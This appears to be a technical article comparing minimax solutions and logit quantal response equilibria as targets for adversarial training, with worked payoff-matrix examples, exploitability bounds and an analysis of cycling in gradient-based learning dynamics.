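# Minimax and Quantal Response Equilibria as Targets for Adversarial Training

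## Adversarial training as a game, and two ways to solve it

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods that prepare a system for difficult conditions by training it against an opponent. The system, called the learner, tries to do a task well, and the opponent, called the adversary, earns reward when the learner does badly. Engineers have used these methods on robots, image classifiers and language models.

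In adversarial training, the learner and the adversary have opposing goals, so there is no single score to maximise, and the designer has to choose which pair of behaviours to aim for. The classical choice is the minimax solution, which prepares the learner for an adversary that never makes a mistake. An alternative is the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which both sides favour their better options without always taking the best one. Economists developed it to predict how people behave in laboratory games.

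### A robot and the thing that pushes it

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-legged walker this way. The walker is a flat figure of seven rigid links and six motorised joints. A second neural network, the pusher, receives the same joint angles and velocities, and at every time step it outputs two numbers per foot that specify a push. The pusher's reward is the negative of the walker's. Training alternates between improving the walker against a frozen pusher and improving the pusher against a frozen walker.

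The adversary pushes the robot during training because simulators get physics wrong in more ways than anyone can list in advance. Pinto and colleagues noticed that many of these errors act like extra forces. If the floor has more friction than the simulator assumed, for example, the effect on a foot is roughly that of a backward shove. A robot that copes with well-chosen shoves should therefore also cope with ice or a heavier torso. They limited the adversary's force because an adversary with unlimited force can always knock the robot over, which teaches the learner nothing useful. In tests without an adversary, their best walking policy scored 5,854 on average, against 5,418 for the best policy from ordinary training. On the hopping and swimming robots, ordinary training scored about one per cent higher.

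Write $\mu$ for the learner's way of acting, $\nu$ for the adversary's, and $J(\mu,\nu)$ for the total reward the learner can expect when the two meet. The training problem is then

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\mu,\nu).$$

The inner step of the formula finds the pushes that most hurt each candidate way of walking. The outer step then selects the way of walking whose worst case is least bad. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from this formulation.

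### Minimax with four numbers

A much smaller game shows what solving that problem involves. Suppose the robot can guard one foot at a time and the adversary can push one foot at a time. A right guess keeps the robot walking, further on its strong left side than on its right. A wrong guess puts it on the floor. The payoff matrix lists the metres walked for each pair of choices:

| | Adversary pushes left | Adversary pushes right |
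|---|---|---|
| **Learner guards left** | 3 | 0 |
| **Learner guards right** | 0 | 1 |

The game is zero-sum, so every metre the learner gains is a metre the adversary loses. A best response is a player's highest-scoring choice against a fixed opponent. The adversary's best response to a robot that always guards left is to push right. The robot's best response is then to guard right, which makes the adversary switch to pushing left, and the cycle continues, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. The order of play also matters. The robot can always get at least 1 metre if it sees the push coming, but it cannot guarantee itself any distance if it has to commit first.

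Both problems go away once the players may randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If the robot guards left with probability $p$, it expects $3p$ metres when the adversary pushes left and $1-p$ when the adversary pushes right. A perfect adversary picks the direction with the smaller value, so the robot does best by making the two equal, at $p = 1/4$. That guarantees the robot 0.75 metres on average whatever the adversary does. By the same calculation, the adversary's best strategy is to push left with probability $1/4$, which holds the robot to an average of 0.75 metres whatever the robot does.

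John von Neumann proved in 1928 that max–min always equals min–max in games of this kind when players can use mixed strategies, so it no longer matters who commits first. This result is called the minimax theorem. The common figure is the value of the game, the learner's strategy is its minimax solution, and the two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium because each is a best response to the other. The solution can look odd. Here the robot spends three quarters of its time guarding the foot where success brings a smaller reward, because the adversary would aim there if the robot guarded it any less.

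### The soft alternative

Equilibrium play is often a poor forecast of what people do. In the centipede game, two players take turns either grabbing the larger share of a growing pot or passing the pot to the other player. Reasoning backward from the last turn implies that the first player should grab at once. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018), a primer on the theory that grew out of such results, reports that fewer than one in ten do so in the laboratory.

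That theory began with *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995), which borrowed an idea from psychologists such as Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce. In experiments in their field, people judged which of two lights was brighter. They erred often when the lights were close in brightness and seldom when they were far apart. In a game, expected payoff takes the place of brightness, so players often make mistakes that lose them little expected payoff and rarely make ones that lose them a lot. McKelvey and Palfrey kept game theory's idea of equilibrium, in that each player weighs its options against the other's actual play, including errors.

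The usual version is the logit QRE. Let $A$ be the payoff matrix, $u_a = (A\nu)_a$ the payoff the learner expects from action $a$, and $w_b = (A^{\top}\mu)_b$ the payoff the learner gets on average when the adversary plays $b$. Then

$$\mu(a) = \frac{\exp(u_a/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(u_{a'}/\tau)}, \qquad \nu(b) = \frac{\exp(-w_b/\tau)}{\sum_{b'}\exp(-w_{b'}/\tau)}.$$

Each formula contains the other player's strategy, so a QRE is a pair of strategies that satisfies both formulas at once. The same formulas follow if both players maximize perfectly but misread every payoff by a random amount drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) repeats this interpretation.

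The number $\tau$ is the temperature. As it falls to zero, each response turns into a best response, and McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit QRE then approaches Nash equilibria. As it rises to infinity, every action becomes equally likely. Economists usually write the formulas with the inverse, $\lambda = 1/\tau$, and call it the rationality or precision parameter. Solving the two equations numerically for the foot-guarding game gives:

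| Temperature | Learner guards left | Adversary pushes left |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 52% | 47% |
| 1 | 51% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 23% |
| approaching 0 | 25% | 25% |

At temperature 1 the adversary is already close to its minimax play, while the learner chooses almost at random. Both have the same temperature, but they face different payoff gaps. Against an adversary that pushes left 26% of the time, guarding left earns the learner 0.78 metres and guarding right earns 0.74, and a gap of four centimetres has little effect at that temperature. The temperature $\tau$ sets how large a payoff gap has to be before a player reacts to it, so two players with the same $\tau$ can differ in how random they look. It also has the same units as the payoff, so a temperature of 1 when the walk is measured in metres becomes 100 when it is measured in centimetres. A drawback of this softness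 is that a perfect adversary can exploit a learner that guards left half the time.

### Where the entropy comes in

Machine-learning researchers mostly arrive at the same formulas by another road. The entropy of a strategy, $\mathcal{H}(\mu) = -\sum_a \mu(a)\log\mu(a)$, measures how random it is: zero for a certain choice, largest for a uniform one. Entropy regularization pays each player a bonus for it. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, write the resulting game as

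$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mu^{\top}A\nu + \tau\mathcal{H}(\mu) - \tau\mathcal{H}(\nu).$$

The adversary's entropy has a minus sign because the adversary is minimizing, so it too gains by being random. To find the learner's best choice, hold $\nu$ fixed, maximize over $\mu$, and use a constant $c$ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

$$u_a - \tau\log\mu(a) - \tau = c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu(a) = e^{u_a/\tau}\,e^{-1-c/\tau}.$$

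The last factor is the same for every action, so it cancels when we divide by the sum, leaving the logit formula. The derivation for the adversary is the same, with the sign of the payoff reversed. An error-prone player in the original game therefore chooses each action with the same probability as a perfect maximizer with a preference for randomness.

The entropy terms in this rewriting make the objective strictly concave for the learner and strictly convex for the adversary. As Cen and colleagues note, the game then has exactly one solution at any temperature above zero, whereas the plain game can have many. Goeree and colleagues warn that a logit QRE need not be unique outside zero-sum games.

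A Markov game models a task like walking, where a robot acts many times and each action changes the situation it faces next. At each step, both players see the current state and both act, the learner collects a reward and the adversary its negative, and the two actions together determine the next state, possibly with some randomness. A strategy, now usually called a policy, gives a probability distribution over actions for every state, and $J$ is the sum of the rewards, with later ones reduced by a discount factor. In the game that Pinto and colleagues set up, max–min still equals min–max, and the value and the minimax solution carry over. A player can be soft either about its whole plan or separately at each state. McKelvey and Palfrey worked out the state-by-state version, called agent QRE, in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement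 Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) notes that the two versions do not generally agree. Learning algorithms for control tend to use the state-by-state version.

### A description of the opponent, or an aid to the optimizer

There are two different reasons to want a soft solution, which the literature does not always distinguish. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions in neighbouring sentences that QRE models people who deviate from Nash equilibrium and that it helps to build algorithms that converge to a single equilibrium.

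Softness can be read as a description of a fallible adversary, perhaps a person, whose temperature has to be estimated. Laboratory experiments give this reading some support. In one battle-of-the-sexes experiment, where two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, the symmetric equilibrium has each player give way 25% of the time. The players gave way 37% of the time, and a logit QRE with $\lambda = 0.4$ predicts about 40%. With the same $\lambda$, Goeree and colleagues get close to the cooperation rate of 20 to 25% in a prisoner's dilemma. They add that there is no general reason to expect a value that fits one experiment to fit the next, which makes it hard to infer a future attacker's temperature from past experiments.

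Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that QRE can fit any behaviour in any single game if the modeller may choose the noise freely. Goeree and colleagues reply that nobody uses QRE that freely. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across actions, as in the logit form, a prisoner's dilemma QRE can never have more than half the players cooperating. They admit that this restriction is weak.

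Goeree and Louis (2018) raise an objection in *M Equilibrium* that seems harder to answer. Under QRE, players make mistakes when choosing but hold exactly correct beliefs about each other, even though it takes a computer to work those beliefs out. Goeree and Louis had people play five versions of a matching game much like the foot-guarding one, designed so that the Nash equilibrium and QRE predictions were the same in every version. Behaviour changed significantly from version to version, and the players' beliefs did not match what their opponents did.

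None of this matters much when softness is only a computational device. The adversary may then be perfect, and the temperature only makes the solution easier to compute. Best responses can change abruptly. If the adversary pushes left 26% of the time, the robot's best response is always to guard left, but at 24% it is never to guard left. A training algorithm that follows such responses swings between extremes. Over the same change, the logit response at temperature 1 goes from guarding left 51% of the time to 49%. Cen and colleagues therefore treat QRE as a smoothing scheme for finding a Nash equilibrium, since the two nearly coincide at a low enough temperature.

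*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily the vocabularies mix. It uses "bounded rationality", the economists' phrase for fallible reasoning, to describe an adversary that is a simulated force on a robot's body. Training lowers the adversary's temperature until the adversary is fully rational, so the softness is a computational aid and not a model of a fallible opponent. The right final temperature depends on which of these is intended. An estimate of a fallible opponent should stay at the value fitted to the data, while a computational aid should shrink towards zero, and any of it that remains is error. The two uses also need different evidence. Experiments on students cannot show that entropy steadies the training of a walking robot, and a steadier robot is no evidence about how people attack.

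Alternatives to QRE as a model of limited reasoning include level-k models and M equilibrium. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium requires only that players choose better options more often and that their beliefs rank the options correctly, so it predicts a region of possible play, whereas QRE predicts a point. *S Equilibrium* (2023) argues that this region can be unrealistically large even in simple games.

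Neither has caught on in machine learning the way QRE has, probably more for mathematical reasons than psychological ones. Level-k players above level 0 still best respond, so their strategies can still jump when payoffs change slightly, and a region doesn't give an optimizer a specific target. The logit QRE changes smoothly with the payoffs, and in a zero-sum game a programmer gets it by adding two entropy terms to the existing objective. With the opponent held fixed, a player's QRE policy maximizes expected reward plus $\tau$ times entropy, which Sokota and colleagues call soft-optimal. Standard software already looks for such policies, so Reddi and colleagues could build their method on soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm designed for a single agent with no adversary.

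## What each solution guarantees in the worst case

A learner that trains towards a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) prepares for an adversary that makes mistakes. If the real adversary makes none, the learner may earn less than the minimax solution would have guaranteed. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. A minimax strategy has zero exploitability, while a QRE strategy's exploitability depends on the temperature, the number of actions and the payoffs.

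### One game at several temperatures

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, follows the QRE of a small zero-sum game as the temperature falls. The learner's payoffs are:

| | Adversary plays column 1 | Adversary plays column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays row 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **Learner plays row 2** | −1 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the learner plays row 1, and $q$ the probability that the adversary plays column 1. The learner averages $3p-1$ against column 1 and $1-2p$ against column 2. As in the foot-guarding game, the learner's worst-case average is highest where the two are equal, at $p=0.4$. The learner then averages 0.2 against either column, which is the value of the game. The adversary's minimax strategy is $q=0.4$.

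Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives the learner's average for any pair of strategies:

$$J(p,q) = 5pq-2p-2q+1 = 0.2 + 5(p-0.4)(q-0.4).$$

For the QRE, only payoff differences matter. Row 1 pays the learner $5q-2$ more than row 2, and column 1 pays the learner $5p-2$ more than column 2. The logit formulas therefore reduce to

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(5q-2)/\tau}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{(5p-2)/\tau}}.$$

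At temperature 1, the numerical solution is $p\approx0.4887$ and $q\approx0.3909$. When these two strategies meet, the learner averages $0.2+5(0.0887)(-0.0091)\approx0.196$. Its worst case is the smaller of $3p-1\approx0.466$ and $1-2p\approx0.023$, so its exploitability is about 0.177. The same steps at other temperatures give:

| Temperature | Learner plays row 1 | Adversary plays column 1 | Learner's average in equilibrium | Learner's worst case |
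|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.199 | 0.163 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.198 |
| approaching 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.01, the learner's average score at equilibrium barely changes, while its worst-case score rises almost ninefold. A developer who measured only the score against the training adversary would see 0.196 at temperature 1, two per cent below the game's value. A perfect adversary would hold the same learner to 0.023 by always playing column 2. The learner scores higher against the soft adversary because 39% of the time that adversary makes the mistake of playing column 1, which gives the learner 0.466.

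A minimax learner earns exactly 0.2 against the same soft adversary, because the second term of $J$ is zero at $p=0.4$. The QRE strategy does slightly worse than minimax in this game, even against the adversary it was designed for, so any advantage of softness here must come from easier training.

The softened objective can also mislead, because it includes the entropy terms. At temperature 1, its value at the QRE is about 0.220, although the learner earns only 0.196. Garrido-Merchán gives a single-player example with three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The entropy-regularized value is 1.680 at temperature 1 and 1.0007 at temperature 0.1, so anyone who lowers the temperature during training sees the reported value drop by about 0.68 with no loss of reward. He also advises computing exploitability in the original game, because a QRE has zero exploitability in the softened game by construction.

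### How much exploitability a temperature allows

The entropy of a distribution over $n$ actions is between 0 and $\log n$ (natural logarithm), which gives a general bound. Suppose the learner has $n$ actions, the adversary has $m$, and both play at temperature $\tau$. Let $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ be the QRE, $J^*$ the learner's average payoff there, excluding entropy terms, and $v$ the value of the game.

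Against $\nu^*$, the learner's strategy $\mu^*$ maximizes payoff plus $\tau$ times entropy. For any other strategy $\mu$, therefore,

$$\mu^\top A\nu^* \le J^* + \tau\mathcal{H}(\mu^*) - \tau\mathcal{H}(\mu) \le J^* + \tau\log n.$$

A learner that best responds always earns at least the value, whatever the adversary plays, so $v \le J^*+\tau\log n$. The same argument for the adversary shows that no strategy $\nu$ can push the learner's payoff below $J^*-\tau\log m$. Subtracting one from the other gives

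$$v-\min_\nu \mu^{*\top}A\nu \ \le\ \tau(\log n+\log m).$$

*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses the same two properties to show that low-temperature QREs are approximate Nash equilibria in games with any number of players. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar bound, proportional to $\tau\log n$, for a family of learning rules. However, a temperature low enough to make this bound tight can violate the condition that the paper's proof of local convergence requires.

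If each player has 100 actions, $\log n+\log m$ is about 9.21. A tolerance of 0.01 then gives a temperature of $0.01/9.21$, or roughly 0.001. Cen and colleagues recommend a quarter of that, about 0.0003, because they reserve part of the tolerance for an algorithm that stops before reaching the exact QRE. Their tolerance also applies to a different quantity, the duality gap, which is the learner's exploitability plus the adversary's. In the two-by-two game at temperature 1, the duality gap is 0.195, of which the learner's exploitability is 0.177. Both measures appear in the literature, so a reader comparing figures has to check which one each paper uses.

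A temperature of 0.001 makes players respond sharply to small payoff differences. At the unrounded temperature, $0.01/9.21$, a player picks an action that is worse by 0.01 only one ten-thousandth as often as the better action. These figures hold only if tolerance, temperature and payoffs share a unit, since a QRE depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, as Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025).

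The bound improves when only the adversary is soft. The learner then maximizes

$$S(\mu)=\min_\nu\left[\mu^\top A\nu-\tau\mathcal{H}(\nu)\right]=-\tau\log\sum_{b=1}^{m}e^{-w_b/\tau},$$

where $w_b$ is again the learner's average payoff against attack $b$. This is the log-sum-exp objective, a smooth stand-in for the worst case. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most $m$ times that term, so $S(\mu)$ lies between $\min_b w_b-\tau\log m$ and $\min_b w_b$. Let $\hat\mu$ maximize $S$, and let $\bar\mu$ be a minimax strategy. Then

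$$\min_b w_b(\hat\mu)\ \ge\ S(\hat\mu)\ \ge\ S(\bar\mu)\ \ge\ v-\tau\log m.$$

The exploitability is at most $\tau\log m$, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $m$ is the number of attacks. This bound no longer depends on the number of learner actions. With 100 attacks and a tolerance of 0.01, the temperature can now be as high as about 0.002.

In the two-by-two game, this solution occurs where the soft adversary's response makes the learner indifferent between the rows, at $q=0.4$. Solving for $p$ gives $p=0.4+0.081\tau$, so the exploitability is $0.162\tau$, against a bound of $0.693\tau$. At temperature 1, the learner's worst case is 0.038, compared with 0.023 when both players are soft. Softening the adversary therefore causes most of the loss in this game, and the bounds are several times larger than the actual loss. They are much tighter in games with many attacks.

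### Harmless attacks that hide a dangerous one

Suppose a learner chooses between two plans. The safe plan always has a payoff of −1. The fast plan has a payoff of −10 against one dangerous attack and 0 against all the others. However many harmless attacks there are, the minimax solution is to always take the safe plan, because any chance of taking the fast plan lowers the worst-case expected payoff.

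A logit adversary with a temperature of 3, responding to the fast plan, gives the dangerous attack a weight of $e^{10/3}\approx28$ and each harmless attack a weight of 1. With 10 attacks, the adversary picks the dangerous one with probability $28/(28+9)\approx0.76$, so the fast plan averages about −7.6 and the safe plan is clearly better. With 1,000 attacks, the probability falls to $28/(28+999)\approx0.027$. The fast plan now averages about −0.27 and looks better than the safe one, although its worst case is unchanged. The ranking flips once there are 253 harmless attacks.

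A learner that maximizes the log-sum-exp objective can also mix the two plans. If it takes the fast plan with probability $s$, its payoff is $-1-9s$ against the dangerous attack and $-1+s$ against any harmless one. Raising $s$ therefore helps until the soft adversary picks the dangerous attack 10% of the time. With $k$ harmless attacks, that happens at

$$s=\frac{\tau}{10}\log\frac{k}{9},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The results at temperature 3 are:

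| Attacks in total | Fast plan's average against the logit adversary | How often the trained learner takes the fast plan | Trained learner's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7.6 | 0% | −1 |
| 100 | −2.2 | 72% | −7.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.27 | 100% | −10 |

With 1,000 attacks and a temperature below about 2, the exploitability is $4.2\tau$ and the bound is $6.9\tau$, so the factor $\log m$ in the bound reflects a real danger. This factor rises to about 1,080 if each attack is a text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

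The cause is a property of the logit formula called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio between the probabilities of two attacks is

$$\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(b')}=e^{(w_{b'}-w_b)/\tau},$$

which contains only the payoffs of those two attacks. Against the fast plan, the dangerous attack is always 28 times as likely as any single harmless one. Each new harmless attack keeps that ratio and takes a little probability from everything else, and 999 small shares add up to far more than one large one. A real attacker who had found the dangerous attack would have no reason to use it less often because someone extended the list with useless ones.

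Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, trace this assumption to Luce and recall a 1960 objection by the economist Gérard Debreu. Adding a duplicate of one option should barely change the choice between that option and the others, but the logit formula treats the duplicate as a separate new option.

The same problem arises in language-model evaluation. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) rated 17 models in a game where one player picks a prompt and two others pick models to answer it. They then added up to 500 redundant copies of prompts on which one leading model did badly. The copies changed the ranking when the researchers used ordinary entropy to select the equilibrium, but not when they used an entropy measure that recognizes duplicates. Their game has three players and many equilibria,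 so the starting point of the QRE path can affect where it ends even as the temperature goes to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the harm disappears as the temperature goes to zero, because $\tau\log m$ also goes to zero.

A designer who wants to keep the temperature up can change the weights instead. Uniform play is the logit adversary's default, and a prior $\rho(b)$ over attacks replaces it with another default:

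$$\nu(b)=\frac{\rho(b)\,e^{-w_b/\tau}}{\sum_{b'}\rho(b')\,e^{-w_{b'}/\tau}}.$$

If the dangerous attack has a prior of 10%, the fast plan averages −7.6 at temperature 3, however finely the designer divides the other 90%. The log-sum-exp learner, with these weights inside its sum, then always takes the safe plan. If the prior is only 0.1%, the fast plan's average is back to −0.27. The fast plan looks better than the safe plan only when the prior is below about 0.4%.

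The prior also replaces the number of attacks in the bound. Let $\hat b$ be the attack that hurts the trained learner most. Putting the weights into the log-sum-exp argument gives an exploitability of at most

$$\tau\log\frac{1}{\rho(\hat b)}.$$

With a uniform prior, the bound is again $\tau\log m$. The bound grows without limit as the prior on the worst attack approaches zero, and there is no bound if that prior is zero. A designer who sets the prior from past incidents should therefore give some weight to attacks that nobody has used yet.

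Choosing good weights is hard because the designer often does not know which attacks are dangerous. Liu and colleagues compute the weights from payoffs, counting two actions as duplicates if they produce the same payoffs whatever the other players do. This rule puts the 999 harmless attacks in one group and the dangerous attack in another. Each group gets a prior of one half, and the fast plan averages about −9.7. The method needs payoffs for every attack, or at least a good sample of them, so it cannot help with an attack that nobody has tried. Gui and Taşkesen derive the same weighted formula from a model in which players know how large the error on each action tends to be but not how the errors depend on one another. Unequal weights can therefore also describe an adversary who makes mistakes.

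*Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) gives each player its own temperature and its own prior over mixed strategies. It recovers the ordinary minimax value by lowering the temperatures to zero, first for the player who responds and then for the player who leads. A prior that rules out no strategy therefore affects the result only while at least one temperature is above zero.

### Minimax against a fallible adversary

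One might expect a strategy designed for a perfect opponent to do badly against an imperfect one, but in a zero-sum game it cannot fall below the value. Let $\bar\mu$ be a minimax strategy, so that its average payoff $w_b$ is at least $v$ against every attack $b$. An adversary may choose its attack by careful calculation, by habit, with a faulty program or by tossing a coin. Whatever the method, it results in some probability distribution $\nu$ over the attacks, and

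$$\bar\mu^\top A\nu=\sum_b\nu(b)\,w_b\ \ge\ \sum_b\nu(b)\,v = v.$$

A minimax strategy earns at least $v$ on average against every pure strategy, so it also earns at least $v$ against any mixture of them. This proof doesn't depend on the adversary's rationality, so the guarantee covers logit adversaries at every temperature, level-k players and opponents that no theory describes. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) calls a strategy safe if it guarantees at least the value of the game. By the bounds above, a QRE strategy's guarantee falls short of the value by at most $\tau(\log n+\log m)$.

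The guarantee also holds over many rounds against an adversary that learns from earlier ones, since the same inequality applies in each round given the history so far. It requires the learner to draw its action afresh each round and keep the draw hidden until the adversary has moved. In the two-by-two game, an adversary that could see the draw would hold the learner to −1 every time, because each row contains a −1. Even with a hidden draw, the learner may get −1 in a single round, since the figure of 0.2 is an average.

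Minimax doesn't guarantee that the learner will profit from the adversary's mistakes. The learner earns more than the value only if the adversary plays an attack with $w_b$ above $v$. The two-by-two game has no such attack, so an adversary that plays column 1 every time still concedes only 0.2 to the minimax learner. A learner that noticed the habit could play row 1 and earn 2. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) makes the same point about Nash strategies in two-player zero-sum games. It adds that exploiting an opponent is very difficult in large games, where a player sees only a small part of how the opponent would act.

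### Where the guarantee ends

The proof sums only over the attacks in the model, so the guarantee covers only those attacks. If the two-by-two game had a third column that gave the learner −3 in both rows, a learner that had solved the game with only the first two columns would have a worst case of −3. A walking robot trained against limited pushes on its feet has no guarantee against a stronger push or a pull on its torso.

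The guarantee weakens gradually for attacks that resemble modelled ones. Suppose that, for every action the learner can take, its payoff against a new attack is at most $d$ below its payoff against some fixed mixture of the modelled attacks. The minimax strategy gets at least $v$ against the mixture, so it gets at least $v-d$ against the new attack. The same reasoning covers errors in the modelled payoffs. If the true payoffs are nowhere more than $d$ below the modelled ones, the guarantee falls by at most $d$. A designer can use this bound to argue that a simulator is close enough, but only with some evidence about the size of $d$.

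Many real opponents do not have interests exactly opposed to the learner's. A thief, for example, wants money, and the owner's loss is only a side effect. In such non-zero-sum games, the learner can still choose a maximin strategy, which has the highest worst-case payoff and guarantees at least that payoff, called the security level. Finding this strategy requires only the learner's own payoffs. Unlike in zero-sum games, however, a maximin strategy may not be part of a Nash equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy may not guarantee the security level.

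Garrido-Merchán's version of battle of the sexes shows the difference. Two people choose between opera and football and earn nothing if they choose differently. If both choose opera, the first earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both choose football, these payoffs are reversed. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but if each person follows the equilibrium they prefer, they choose differently and earn nothing. The first person could have guaranteed an average of 2/3 by choosing opera with probability 1/3.

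When a game has several equilibria, players who follow different ones can fall below their security levels. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) describe this as a general weakness of equilibrium play in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests...*. *Safe Equilibrium* notes that a Nash strategy can earn arbitrarily little in such games, but warns that a maximin strategy will probably be far too cautious.

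That warning doesn't always apply. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games in which two maximin players both earn more than they would in any Nash equilibrium. The result survives small changes to the payoffs, and such games exist whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. But the comparison assumes that both players use maximin, which is a strong assumption to make about an attacker.

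A third player can also break the guarantee, even if all the payoffs sum to zero. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* explains that this is because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if a dummy player receives the negative of the other two players' total payoff. A learner facing several attackers can keep its guarantee by treating them as one adversary that chooses all their actions together. This may be too pessimistic if the attackers cannot coordinate.

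The exploitability bounds for QRE no longer limit the learner's worst-case loss outside two-player zero-sum games. A low temperature still limits how much each player could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, so the QRE is still close to a Nash equilibrium in that sense. But a Nash equilibrium strategy may not protect the learner if the opponent plays something else, and even an opponent that best responds can greatly reduce the learner's payoff by the way it breaks ties.

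## How training towards exact minimax goes wrong

The minimax guarantee holds only for a learner that has reached the minimax solution, and training often fails to reach it. In most adversarial training, each player repeatedly takes a small gradient step, changing its parameters in the direction that most improves its own payoff. Each player calculates that direction as if its opponent's parameters were fixed, but the opponent is updating them too.

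### Cycling

The simplest example gives each player one number. The learner picks $x$ to maximize $f(x,y)=xy$ and the adversary picks $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x=y=0$, because any other $x$ lets the adversary make the payoff as negative as it likes. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t.$$

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms:

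$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

Every step therefore takes the players further from the solution. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. After 500 steps, the players have circled the solution about eight times and are about 12 times as far from it as when they started. On a training curve, the learner's score swings between positive and negative, and the swings become about 145 times larger over those 500 steps.

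Smaller steps reduce the drift, but the players still circle. With a step size of 0.01, the same eight laps take 5,000 steps and the distance grows by 28%. If the players take turns updating, $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ stays constant, so the drift stops, but they keep circling at roughly the same distance.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that a large family of learning rules behaves this way. In these rules, each player keeps a running total $S_a(t)$ of what each action $a$ would have earned so far, and plays the strategy

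$$\mu(t)=\arg\max_{\mu}\Big\{\sum_a \mu(a)\,S_a(t)-h(\mu)\Big\}.$$

The regularizer $h$ is a convex penalty that stops the player from putting all its probability on the action with the highest total. If $h$ is negative entropy, the rule is the logit formula applied to the running totals.

Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. In continuous time, from almost every starting point, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to their starting point infinitely often. This behavior, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence. If every equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the probabilities of those actions tend to zero and play generally keeps cycling among the rest. The rules converge to a point only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it.

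The proof relies on two properties of the learning process. First, an action's payoff depends on the opponent's strategy and not on the player's own, so the differences between running totals change in a way that preserves volume, and a region of starting points can never shrink to a single point. Second, a quantity stays constant along each path, as $x^2+y^2$ does in the $xy$ game when the steps are tiny, and this keeps the paths bounded. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that in a flow with both properties, almost every path keeps returning close to its starting point.

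In the foot-guarding game, let $p$ be the probability that the robot guards left and $q$ the probability that the adversary pushes left. With entropy as the regularizer, the rule becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=4q-1,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=1-4p.$$

If both players start at 50%, the robot's probability of guarding left oscillates forever between 4% and 61% instead of settling at the minimax value of 25%. When the robot guards left only 4% of the time, an adversary that always pushes left holds it to 0.13 metres, compared with a game value of 0.75 metres. The protection a developer gets therefore depends on when training stops.

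The strategies cycle, but their averages over time match the equilibrium. Over a full cycle $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ return to their starting values, so the right-hand sides must average zero, which means $p$ and $q$ each average exactly 1/4. The same reasoning works in other zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action: the running totals never drift far apart, so the time averages of the strategies approach an equilibrium. A player's regret, which is how much more the best fixed action would have earned per round, also falls towards zero. Low regret is therefore not evidence that the current strategies have settled.

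Averaging strategies is easy when they are stored as tables of probabilities, but averaging two neural networks' weights does not average their behaviour. For example, a unit that computes $b\tanh(az)$ from an input $z$ gives the same output with $a=b=1$ as with $a=b=-1$, but averaging those weights gives $a=b=0$, which makes the output always zero. To play the average strategy properly, a developer has to save the network at many points in training and draw one copy at random for each episode. Training another network to imitate this mixture saves storage but adds errors.

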